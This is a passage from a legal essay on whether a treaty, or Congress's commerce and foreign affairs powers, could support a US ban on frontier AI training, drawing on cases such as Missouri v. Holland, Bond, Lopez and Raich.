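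The decision did not last. A rock slide had wrecked the main American power station at the Falls in June 1956, and according to *Federal Power Commission v. Tuscarora Indian Nation*, a later Supreme Court case about the same project, the resulting shortage of electricity pushed Congress to settle its differences. In August 1957, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-159* (1957) directed the Commission to license the Power Authority. That ended the dispute, so in November the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Public Power Association v. Power Authority of New York* (1957) vacated the lower court's judgment as moot. Bazelon's opinion therefore binds no one, though a judge could still find it persuasive.

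Henkin had taken the other side in an article published before the ruling, which Oliver (1957) cites in *Treaties, the Senate, and the Constitution* as a defense of the Senate's power. In 1959 Henkin still cited that article against the D.C. Circuit's opinion and referred readers to it for examples of American treaty provisions meant basically for domestic effect. Such provisions clearly have a history, but the Niagara reservation is hard to defend under his usual test, which depends on what nations care enough to bargain about, because Canada had disclaimed any interest in the reservation. It is easier to defend if one judges it, as Bastian did, together with the treaty it helped to pass.

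Bastian also warned that the majority had put the whole treaty at risk. If the Senate would not have consented without the reservation, a court that ignores the reservation holds the country to a deal the Senate never approved. Bazelon relied on an 1898 case in which the Supreme Court had enforced a treaty with Native American tribes without the Senate's amendments. Bastian pointed out that nobody had told the tribes about those amendments, so the Court was protecting them from a trick. An AI treaty could raise the same problem on a larger scale. If the Senate agreed to a cap only on a domestic condition and a court then removed the condition, the United States would be bound to China by a cap on terms that might not have won 67 votes.

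### Why domestic motives prove little

The President and the Senate nearly always have domestic reasons for making a treaty. The bird treaty protected the crops of American farmers, and the narcotics treaties helped officials who wanted stricter drug laws at home. Senators who believe that frontier training could kill people will want to stop it in Texas as well as in China. The two-thirds requirement makes mixed motives more likely, because 67 senators will seldom all support a treaty for the same reason.

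A domestic motive is also not improper in itself. Racial prejudice can invalidate an official decision even if the official had other reasons, because the Constitution forbids acting on it. Wanting safer laboratories at home, by contrast, is a good reason for a government to act, though on Golove's view it isn't enough by itself to support a treaty. A judge therefore doesn't need to rule out domestic motives, and should ask only whether the treaty makers also had a real foreign aim.

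This standard is lenient, and it should be. A stricter standard that required the foreign aim to be the main one would penalize a President for negotiating a treaty that was also good for Americans. It would also require judges to weigh motives against each other, which is much harder than deciding whether a foreign aim existed at all.

### Signs of a real bargain

A judge cannot directly know the motives of a President and 67 senators, so he or she would have to rely on the treaty's terms and the circumstances in which it was made.

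The most useful sign that a treaty is genuine is that the partner accepts a duty that burdens it. Equal wording is not enough to show this, because a promise not to train frontier models burdens China heavily and a country without large data centers hardly at all. A one-sided treaty can also be genuine under Golove's test, but the government should then be able to say what the United States got in return.

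A country that can build frontier systems, or soon could, is an obvious partner for an AI treaty. Some countries without frontier developers matter too. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, so a treaty in which the Netherlands restricted sales of those machines would be a serious bargain. A country with cheap electricity and room for data centers might also be a sensible partner if American companies were likely to move there.

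Provisions for inspection are good evidence that a treaty isn't a pretext, because a government that wants the other side to comply will usually want to check. Their absence is weaker evidence that it is one. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such provisions, and countries sometimes accept a promise they can't verify or rely on satellites and spies instead.

The statute should also match the treaty. Courts have let Congress go somewhat beyond a treaty's text to make its main rule work, so a few extra provisions would not show pretext. Using a treaty on training runs to regulate chatbots for children would be more suspicious. Similar wording is not conclusive, however. The chemical weapons statute in *Bond* closely followed the convention's text, and prosecutors still used it against a local assault.

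Finally, Congress may have rejected the same rule before the President took it to another country. That is a reason to look closely, but there can be an innocent explanation. A senator might vote against a purely American ban because it would hand the lead to China, and then vote for a treaty that stops both countries. The defeat is much stronger evidence of pretext if the treaty offers Congress nothing that the bill lacked. Henkin notes that Congress may also do the reverse and pass a law because the Senate has rejected a treaty on the same subject.

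| | Reciprocal cap | Exclusive project | Wide ban | Nominal treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the partner accept a costly duty? | Yes | Yes, if it closes its own private laboratories | Yes | No |
| Can the partner build frontier systems? | Yes | Depends on who joins | Yes, if rival AI states join | No |
| Is there inspection? | Yes | Probably, through the joint work and checks on other sites | Practical for large runs, hard for small ones | No |
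| Does the statute fit the treaty? | Easy to arrange | Depends on how the United States picks participants | Depends on how clearly the treaty covers small runs and research | Easy to arrange, since the partner would accept any wording |

The nominal treaty fails on every point except its fit with the statute, which the treaty's makers can arrange, and Congress has already refused the ban. Nothing excuses these failures, because the treaty partner doesn't make chips, isn't a likely place for American laboratories to move, and gives nothing else in return.

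Even Bastian's dissent would be a weak precedent for a self-executing nominal treaty. He emphasized that the Niagara reservation left the decision to both houses of Congress and the President, and he expressly set aside a case in which the Senate demanded some new law as a condition of its consent. A self-executing nominal treaty would take the decision away from the House after the House had helped defeat the ban.

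### Chosen developers and state laws

The exclusive project is harder to judge because the clause granting its monopoly could be essential to the agreement or a favor to one company. If the partner governments insist on closing every private laboratory, including their own, the monopoly is a condition of the agreement. But if the treaty closes every American laboratory except one, whose staff and chips become the American branch of the project, a competitor would naturally suspect that the company had used the treaty to gain a monopoly it could not have won by competing.

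The competitor should not win merely by showing that the chosen company benefits, because somebody has to do the work and a government may have good reasons to choose people who already know how. The better question is the one Bazelon asked about Niagara, which here is whether the partners would object if the United States replaced the chosen company with a rival that met the same security rules. If they would not, the choice of company is a domestic matter, and a judge could treat the clause naming the company as separate from the treaty while leaving the ban and the project in place. Congress would then have to use its ordinary powers to choose the company or authorize somebody else to choose it.

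The negotiating record would help distinguish a real bargain from a pretext. If the Chinese or British government demanded a single operator, that would be good evidence of a bargain. If American officials added the demand late, and their treaty partners accepted it with a note saying it did not concern them, it would closely resemble the Niagara reservation.

A treaty could also be a pretext for freeing AI companies from regulation. Several states have passed AI laws, and many companies would prefer a single national rule. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A later President could try to impose a similar ban through a treaty in which the United States and a friendly government each promise that no state or province will regulate AI. If valid and self-executing, the treaty would override the state laws.

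Foreign governments have an interest in some state laws, and treaties have overridden state laws since the 1790s. If a British developer must follow different rules in each American state, Britain has an ordinary trade complaint. But that complaint covers only British companies. The treaty in *Asakura* protected Japanese subjects from Seattle's rule and left the city free to apply it to others. If an AI treaty also freed American companies from state law, the government would need a further reason, such as a common safety standard that both countries wanted every developer to follow. A treaty that overrode state rules without setting a standard to replace them would be hard to explain as anything but domestic deregulation.

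A treaty cap on training would displace relatively few state laws. A state could not authorize a training run that the treaty forbids, but a state law requiring safety reports from smaller developers could usually remain in force. So if an AI treaty had terms meant to replace all state AI regulation, a judge should ask why the other country needed those terms.

### Whether courts may decide

The government might ask the judge to dismiss the company's suit under the political question doctrine, without considering any of this. Under that doctrine, courts decline to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to the other branches or that have no workable legal standard. In the leading treaty case, Goldwater v. Carter (1979), Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued after President Carter ended the mutual defense treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate. The Supreme Court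 ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four Justices called it a political question. Justice Powell rejected that view and thought the suit came too early, because Congress itself had not yet confronted the President.

*Goldwater* would not help the government much against the company in Texas. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four, stressed that the dispute was between two branches of government that had means of fighting back, and that its effects were entirely outside the United States. The company is a private party with no such means, and the treaty would stop its work at home. The Court has also since narrowed the doctrine. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), a case about the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem, it said that judges must decide whether a statute is constitutional even when it involves sensitive foreign affairs.

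Henkin wrote that judges would "ultimately decide" whether a treaty's subject could reasonably be thought to involve international concern. He acknowledged that they might call the validity of a treaty a political question, but doubted that they would refuse to hear a claim that a supposed foreign affairs statute had nothing to do with foreign affairs. Practice supports him, since the courts in *Holland*, *Stutz* and *Lue* rejected the challenges on their merits.

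Courts can review a treaty's subject more easily than its makers' honesty, and two recent cases suggest that judges may treat official explanations very differently. Trump v. Hawaii (2018) concerned a presidential order restricting entry from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. The challengers pointed to the President's earlier statements about Muslims, but the Court upheld the order 5–4 because it could reasonably be understood as resting on national security. A judge who applied that approach to an AI treaty would uphold it if it had any plausible foreign purpose, regardless of what the President had said about it in public.

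The Court reached the opposite result in Department of Commerce v. New York (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census and said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had made up his mind much earlier and that his staff had looked for another department to make the request. The Court, again by five to four, found the explanation contrived and sent the matter back to the agency.

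The census case, which the company would like to rely on, rested on a statute that requires federal agencies to give honest reasons for their actions. That statute does not cover the President or the Senate, but it would apply if Congress told an agency to carry out the treaty and the agency then set a lower cap for reasons unrelated to the other country. *Trump v. Hawaii* is probably the better guide for the treaty itself, although that case concerned the entry of foreigners, where judges are unusually deferential, and the AI treaty would restrict Americans.

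The best reason for judicial review is that the President and Senate, who make treaties, gain power when the treaty power is read broadly. The Senate is poorly placed to enforce a limit on its own authority, and the House, which loses the most, has no vote. Oliver observed in 1957 that the House seemed unconcerned about the steady growth of the Senate's lawmaking power, and he asked how much of that power it was wise to give one chamber. A court is also the only place where a company that lost in the Senate can still argue that the Constitution protects it.

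Those who would leave the matter to the Senate can argue that judges know too little to tell whether a treaty is a pretext. The government may have kept its reasons secret, or obtained a concession from the partner that it can't disclose. A judge who wrongly calls a treaty a pretext insults the other government and puts the United States in breach. If the treaty limits AI training, the other side might respond by resuming training runs it had stopped. The two-thirds vote also makes a treaty with purely domestic aims unlikely, because a treaty needs more Senate votes than an ordinary bill.

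Defenders of this view also say that Congress can cancel a bad treaty's domestic effect by passing a later statute. Henkin counts this as a safeguard but noticed that it may not cover every treaty. In 1889 Justice Field described the power to repeal as covering treaties on subjects within Congress's power, which leaves it unclear whether Congress can override other treaties. Scalia, in his inheritance example, assumed that ordinary legislation could not alter the treaty's code. If he was right, the safeguard would not apply to treaties on subjects outside Congress's own powers.

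The arguments for leaving the matter to the Senate give judges good reason to be cautious, but not to refuse to review the treaty. A judge can read the treaty and ask whether a reasonable senator could have seen a real benefit in dealing with this partner, without questioning anyone about their motives or demanding secret files. The reciprocal cap would easily pass this test. The exclusive project would usually pass too, though a clause that picked an American operator might not count as part of the treaty. The nominal treaty should fail unless the government could point to some benefit from the partner. It might still survive before a judge who followed *Trump v. Hawaii* and accepted that the treaty keeps American companies from moving to the partner's territory, even if none had planned to.

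## Whether Congress could impose the ban without a valid treaty

Even if the company in Texas persuades a judge that the AI treaty is void, either because its subject is domestic or because it was a pretext, the company might not be free to start its training run. Congress can regulate most American business without a treaty, and if that authority covers frontier training, a ban could still be valid within the United States.

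Missouri v. Holland shows how the answer can change over time. Holmes assumed Congress could not have protected migratory birds without a treaty. By 1959 Henkin thought the commerce power would "quite clearly" cover them. Henkin suggested that Holmes had relied on the treaty because he could not have won a majority for a broad view of commerce in 1920. Holmes had been in the minority in the child labor case two years earlier.

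The opinions in *Bond* also do not rule out legislation based on Congress's other powers. Alito would have upheld the chemical weapons statute if another listed power supported it, and Scalia called Congress's other powers "quite robust". Neither justice could rely on the commerce power, because the government had given up that argument.

### Frontier training as commerce

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. In *Lopez*, a case about guns near schools, the Court identified three categories that Congress may regulate under this power: the channels of interstate commerce, the people and things that move in it, and activities that substantially affect it.

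The company's purchases are the easiest part for Congress to reach. Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a shipment from there to Texas is foreign commerce, and a resale from California is interstate commerce. Congress could forbid anyone to buy or ship chips for use in a training run above the cap, and could forbid a cloud company in Virginia to rent out computing power for such a run. Texas escapes much federal regulation of electricity sales because it runs most of its grid separately from the rest of the country, but that exemption depends on how Congress wrote the Federal Power Act, and Congress could write an AI statute differently.

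A law regulating chip purchases would miss a company that already had its chips. Congress could reach that company through the sale of the finished model, which customers in every state would use over the internet. In *Darby*, the 1941 case on wages and hours, the Court let Congress keep lumber made by underpaid workers out of interstate commerce and set wages inside the sawmill to enforce that restriction. Training a model is a kind of manufacturing, so the same reasoning should apply.

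Before 1937, the Court often treated manufacturing as a local activity that came before commerce, so the company's argument about a computation in its own building might have succeeded. The Court changed course that year in a case about a steel company. Henkin took the new doctrine to mean that Congress could regulate what comes before or after interstate commerce, and even strictly local activities if its other rules would not work otherwise. The company also could not avoid the ban by arguing that it destroys commerce instead of regulating it. The Court rejected that argument in 1903, when it upheld a ban on carrying lottery tickets between states.

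Frazier, who wants AI development to go faster, gives one reason to treat frontier training as national. He argues in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* that laboratories cannot afford a separate training run for each state's rules, because training even two versions of a frontier model would be "a billion dollar undertaking". If he is right, a single run in Texas produces the model that the whole country uses, and a rule about the run is a rule about a national product. Frazier also says that states may not regulate frontier development at all. The federal ban does not depend on this further claim, which does not follow from the first because Congress and the states regulate many of the same industries.

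The company might also argue that it is training a model only for its own staff, but Wickard v. Filburn (1942) makes that a weak defense. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, was allowed to grow 11.1 acres of wheat under a federal program meant to raise prices. He planted 23 and said the extra wheat was for use on his farm. The Court unanimously upheld his fine, reasoning that a farmer who uses his own wheat doesn't need to buy any. One farmer doing this has little effect, but many doing it would affect the national price. Similarly, a company that builds its own model doesn't pay another company for access to one.

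*Lopez*, in which a student had carried a gun into his San Antonio high school, is the company's best precedent. The Court struck down the federal ban on guns in school zones because carrying a gun to school is not an economic activity, the law did not require any link between the gun and interstate commerce, and the government's argument needed too many steps, from guns to violence to worse education to a weaker economy. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Court applied the same approach to a law that let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers, even though Congress had collected extensive evidence of the economic cost. Frontier training is much closer to commerce than either activity, because companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run and expect to sell the result.

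The most recent limit also does little to help the company. In National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius (2012), five Justices agreed that Congress could not use the commerce power to require people to buy health insurance, because that power lets Congress regulate commerce but not force people into it, though the requirement survived as a tax. A ban on training would stop a company from doing something it has chosen to do. The case would be more relevant if Congress ordered companies that do no AI work to begin research on AI safety. A duty to move existing chips into a monitored building falls between these examples, but it would probably be valid because the owner has already entered the market by buying the chips.

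### Training and research without a customer

Some training has no obvious connection to a market. An example would be a foundation that bought its chips years ago, powers them with its own solar panels, and trains a model with 2e24 FLOP that it will never sell or share.

Gonzales v. Raich (2005) is the closest precedent. Two Californians used marijuana for medical reasons, as state law allowed. One grew six plants at home, and the other got hers free from people who grew it for her. The Court held 6–3 that Congress could ban what both were doing. It defined economic activity to include the production and consumption of commodities, and it accepted that marijuana grown at home could leak into the illegal market and make that market harder to police. Congress therefore did not have to exempt people who neither bought nor sold the drug.

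The foundation is in much the same position. People buy and sell access to models like the one it is making, and the file could leak or a later director could decide to sell it. A cap that exempted owners who promised never to sell would also be hard to enforce. Congress could strengthen its case by limiting the ban to training on chips that had crossed a state or national border, as it did with guns after *Lopez*. Since almost every advanced chip has crossed one, the limit would exempt hardly anyone.

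*Raich* also shows why Congress may not need a treaty. *Executing the Treaty Power* (Rosenkranz 2005) describes a brief in the case that urged the Court to uphold the drug law as a means of implementing an international narcotics convention, even if the law exceeded the commerce power. The Court upheld the law under the commerce power alone.

Scalia agreed with the result in the case, and wrote that Congress may regulate even noneconomic local activity when a larger regulation of interstate commerce would fail without it. He could therefore uphold an AI ban even if he thought that a treaty adds nothing to Congress's powers. Thomas dissented, saying that if Congress could regulate this, it could regulate "virtually anything". He takes commerce to mean trade and transport, not production. On his views, the foundation would have a good argument against the statute, whether or not the treaty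 was valid.

Banning small training runs is harder to justify. The government could add up their effects, as it did with Filburn's wheat, but only their effects on the market for AI. A hundred separate runs of 1e22 FLOP do not produce one model trained with 1e24, so their dangers don't add up in the same way. The better argument is that a cap that ignored small runs would become unenforceable as training methods improved. Under *Raich*, a court would ask only whether Congress had a rational basis for believing this.

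Unpaid research is the weakest case for the commerce power. A graduate student who works out a more efficient training method and posts it online for free has not made a commodity in the ordinary sense. Arguing that research affects productivity and productivity affects commerce would repeat the argument the government lost in *Lopez*, where the majority feared that this reasoning would let Congress regulate education. A better argument is that publishing the method helps others get around the cap. This is plausible for a paper that makes training ten times cheaper, but much less so for one on a minor improvement.

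Even if the commerce power covered the student, neither it nor a valid treaty would override the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that a system for classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning an order that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Scher led the drafting of the MIRI agreement, so the conclusion comes from someone who favors strict limits.

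### Henkin's foreign affairs power

Henkin suggested that Congress may not need the commerce power for such cases because it has an implied power over foreign affairs. In his view, whatever makes a matter fit for a treaty also makes it fit for ordinary legislation. By contrast, both sides in the fight over the Bricker Amendment had assumed, as Holmes did, that treaties could reach subjects Congress could not.

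He started from cases in which the Court had already accepted part of this. In the Chinese Exclusion Case (1889), it upheld a law that kept out Chinese laborers. The Constitution does not mention a power to exclude foreigners, but the Court reasoned that every independent nation has that power. In United States v. Curtiss-Wright (1936), a case about an embargo on arms sales, Justice Sutherland wrote that power over foreign affairs had passed directly from the British Crown to the federal government and had never belonged to the states. In Perez v. Brownell (1958), the Court let Congress take away an American's citizenship because he had voted in a foreign election.

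Henkin argued that if Congress may do these things because they affect relations with other countries, it should be able to regulate other domestic matters for the same reason. He compared this to the commerce power, which covers both commerce and whatever affects it. He also imagined the Soviet Union limiting its own weapons without any agreement, admitting inspectors to check the limits, and challenging the United States to do the same. He thought it would be odd if Congress could not accept. The AI version would be a Chinese law that stopped large training runs on the condition that America passed a similar one.

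Henkin conceded that the Court's decisions contained "no precedent for so broad a proposition," and later cases have not provided one. The Court still relies partly on the nation's inherent powers in immigration cases, and in *United States v. Lara* it suggested that they might help explain Congress's authority over Native American tribes. But it overruled *Perez* in 1967, and none of the opinions in *Bond* considered whether a general foreign affairs power could support the chemical weapons statute.

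Henkin's thesis also makes Scalia's worry about federal power more serious. In Scalia's example, the government had to find a cooperative partner such as Latvia, but under Henkin's rule Congress could act without one. Henkin himself asked whether anything would remain outside federal control. He answered that the broad commerce and war powers had not destroyed the states, so this one would not either. This answer may be a fair prediction about politics, but it does not identify a legal limit.

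Whether Henkin's foreign affairs power could support an AI ban depends on why the treaty failed. If a judge held that private training does not concern other nations, the same finding would defeat a statute based on that power. If the judge accepted that training concerns other nations but rejected the treaty as a sham, the statute could survive, because Congress would be responding to a real international danger even though the treaty with this partner did nothing about it.

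### Whether a treaty can add to Congress's powers

A different dispute arises when a treaty is valid but Congress's other powers do not cover everything the United States promised in it. Under *Holland*'s second holding, Congress can pass the necessary law anyway. Rosenkranz argues that this holding is wrong and the Court should overrule it. He wrote when the Court had begun to strike down federal laws for exceeding Congress's powers, while treaties covered more and more subjects that states had controlled. Some scholars had suggested that Congress could use a human rights treaty to restore the right to sue that the Court had struck down in *Morrison*.

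In *Bond*, Scalia took the same position. He read the power "to make Treaties" literally, as ending once the treaty exists, and compared it to a civil rights case in which the Court had held that a right to make contracts did not cover the parties' later conduct. On his reading, Congress could pay for negotiators, or for spies to watch the other side's deliberations, but it needed some other power to enforce the finished treaty. Scalia found little earlier authority for either view. A 1901 decision had supported Congress without giving reasons, and an 1836 decision had said that the treaty power could not enlarge federal jurisdiction.

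In *Congress's Limited Power to Enforce Treaties*, Michael Ramsey replies, much as the Constitutional Accountability Center did, that enforcing existing treaties helps the President make future ones. He also points out that Scalia's rule would not protect the states very well, because the President and the Senate could still make a self-executing treaty on the same subject.

Vázquez finds it implausible that the framers would have let the federal government make promises it had no power to keep. They had just abandoned the Articles of Confederation, partly because the states kept violating treaties and Congress could not stop them. He thinks they would have preferred no treaty to one the country was likely to break.

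These replies are more convincing than the literal argument, at least for AI. Rosenkranz would allow a self-executing treaty on a subject outside Congress's powers, but not a statute carrying out a non-self-executing treaty on the same subject. The President and the Senate could then impose the rule without the House, while a law the House had approved would be void. Scalia avoided part of this difficulty by leaving open whether self-executing treaties have limits of their own.

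Neither reply gives Congress unlimited power. Ramsey would have judges decide for themselves what a treaty requires, starting from a presumption that it does not affect purely domestic matters. They would also ask whether the states could carry out those requirements. He thinks the prosecution of Bond failed both tests, since the convention did not cover her conduct and Pennsylvania could have punished it. An AI cap should pass more easily, because its wording would plainly cover private companies and a single state that allowed large training runs could put the United States in breach.

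Vázquez would let Congress enforce a treaty's obligations but not its aspirations, so Congress could no longer rely on a vague treaty to pass almost any AI law it chose. He worries that the Senate might approve vague treaties without much thought because they seem to require nothing. Congress could still enforce a promise to prohibit runs above 1e24 FLOP. To support the wide ban, the treaty would have to specify the small runs and kinds of research that the parties must prohibit.

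### What the statute would have to say

Even if Congress has the power to pass a law, it can lose in court if the law is vague. The majority in *Bond* relied on the rule that judges should be certain of Congress's intent before they read a federal statute as upsetting the usual balance between the federal government and the states. The Court had already used this rule to read federal gun and arson laws narrowly. In *Bond* it found the chemical weapons statute ambiguous because its definition of a chemical weapon was so broad. Chief Justice Roberts noted that the government's reading would make it a federal crime to poison goldfish with vinegar.

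Scalia objected that the definition was perfectly clear and that the majority had found it ambiguous only because they disliked the results. His reading of the text is fair, but that makes the decision more important for anyone drafting an AI law, because broad words may not be enough even if they plainly cover the conduct.

A court might apply the rule less strictly to AI training than to assault, because states have not traditionally regulated AI training. Congress should still write the statute as if the rule applied in full. The statute should give the cap as a number and explain how to count computation, including computation used to train an existing model further. It should say that it covers private training done entirely within one state, on the trainer's own chips, whether or not anyone sells the model. If Congress wants to reach universities and hobbyists, it should name them.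 If the statute defined "frontier training" as any computation used to improve a model, it would cover a student's spam filter, and a judge might cite that example as a reason to read the statute narrowly, as Roberts did with the poisoning of goldfish in Bond.

Courts also presume that federal statutes do not apply abroad, so to stop Americans from moving their training to another country, Congress would have to state expressly that the ban covers their conduct there. The chemical weapons statute contained such a provision.

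Congress would also need to decide how much to leave to an agency. Mark and Scher argue that existing law does not give agencies enough authority over AI. They rely partly on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. If Congress wants officials to lower the cap as training becomes more efficient, the statute should authorize that and specify what they must consider.

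Finally, the statute should depend on the treaty only if Congress wants it to. Courts can uphold a law under any power that supports it, regardless of which power Congress cites, but a law that applies only "while the treaty is in force" could lapse if a court held the treaty void. Congress could avoid this by making findings about the national AI market and stating that the ban continues if the treaty fails.

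### Four routes to the same ban

The government could try to impose the ban in four ways, which differ in who must agree and in what survives a successful challenge to the treaty.

| Route | Who must approve it | Does the treaty power's subject-matter limit apply? | What remains at home if the treaty or agreement is void? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-executing treaty | The President and two thirds of the senators present | Yes | Nothing, until Congress passes a law |
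| Treaty with a statute | The same, then both houses for the statute | Yes, to the treaty | The ban, if another power supports the statute |
| Agreement approved by both houses | The President and both houses | Not directly, since it is not an Article II treaty | The ban, if another power supports the approving law |
| Domestic law alone | Both houses and the President, or two thirds of each house over a veto | No | There is no treaty to lose |

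A self-executing treaty depends more than the other routes on showing that the ban is a proper subject for a treaty. The House also doesn't vote on such a treaty, so no statute would impose the ban if the treaty were held invalid. Thomas's limit would therefore protect the company most on this route.

A treaty paired with a statute is much safer under US law. It may also be safer for the treaty partner, because an American court ruling against the treaty might not release the United States from its promise. Under a rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country can escape a treaty on the ground that it lacked authority under its own law only if the violation was obvious and the domestic rule it broke was fundamentally important. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. American lawyers have argued about subject-matter limits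 on the treaty power for more than two centuries, so a violation would be hard to call obvious. The United States might therefore remain bound by the cap after such a ruling, and a statute based on the commerce power would let it comply.

International agreements approved by both houses of Congress avoid the Treaty Clause. The Senate can approve them by a majority, although its rules have usually required 60 votes to end debate. Henkin describes how the government used this method in 1947 for the agreement that set up the United Nations headquarters in New York. The Attorney General had advised that approval by joint resolution would override state law as fully as a treaty would. Congress also approved the first American-Soviet limits on long-range nuclear missiles by joint resolution, in 1972, so the method has a precedent in arms control.

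Henkin thought the practice of approving international agreements through both houses showed that Congress had broad power over foreign affairs, since it was otherwise hard to explain what authority Congress was using. Vázquez is more cautious and calls the claim that Holland extends to such agreements weak. If he is right, both houses could approve an AI agreement only so far as Congress's own powers allowed. Those powers would probably cover the reciprocal cap but might not cover a ban on unpaid research. The Senate could also object that a promise this important belongs in a treaty.

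A domestic law alone would not bind China or give American inspectors a right to enter Chinese data centers, and for many supporters those commitments are what make the ban worth having. Congress could recover some of this by making the ban take effect only when the President certifies that China has imposed the same one. Henkin lists many American laws that grant foreigners a benefit only if their country does the same for Americans. In one case, Congress passed a patent law of this kind after the Senate had not consented to a treaty, and Germany passed a matching law. But either country could repeal its law without breaking a promise, so each would have less reason to rely on the other than under a treaty.

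The nominal treaty is different because Congress has already refused to pass the ban. Congress very likely had the power to stop the Texas company's training run, but the bill's supporters lacked the votes. If the treaty is void, the President cannot rely on Congress's broad commerce power unless Congress later passes the ban.
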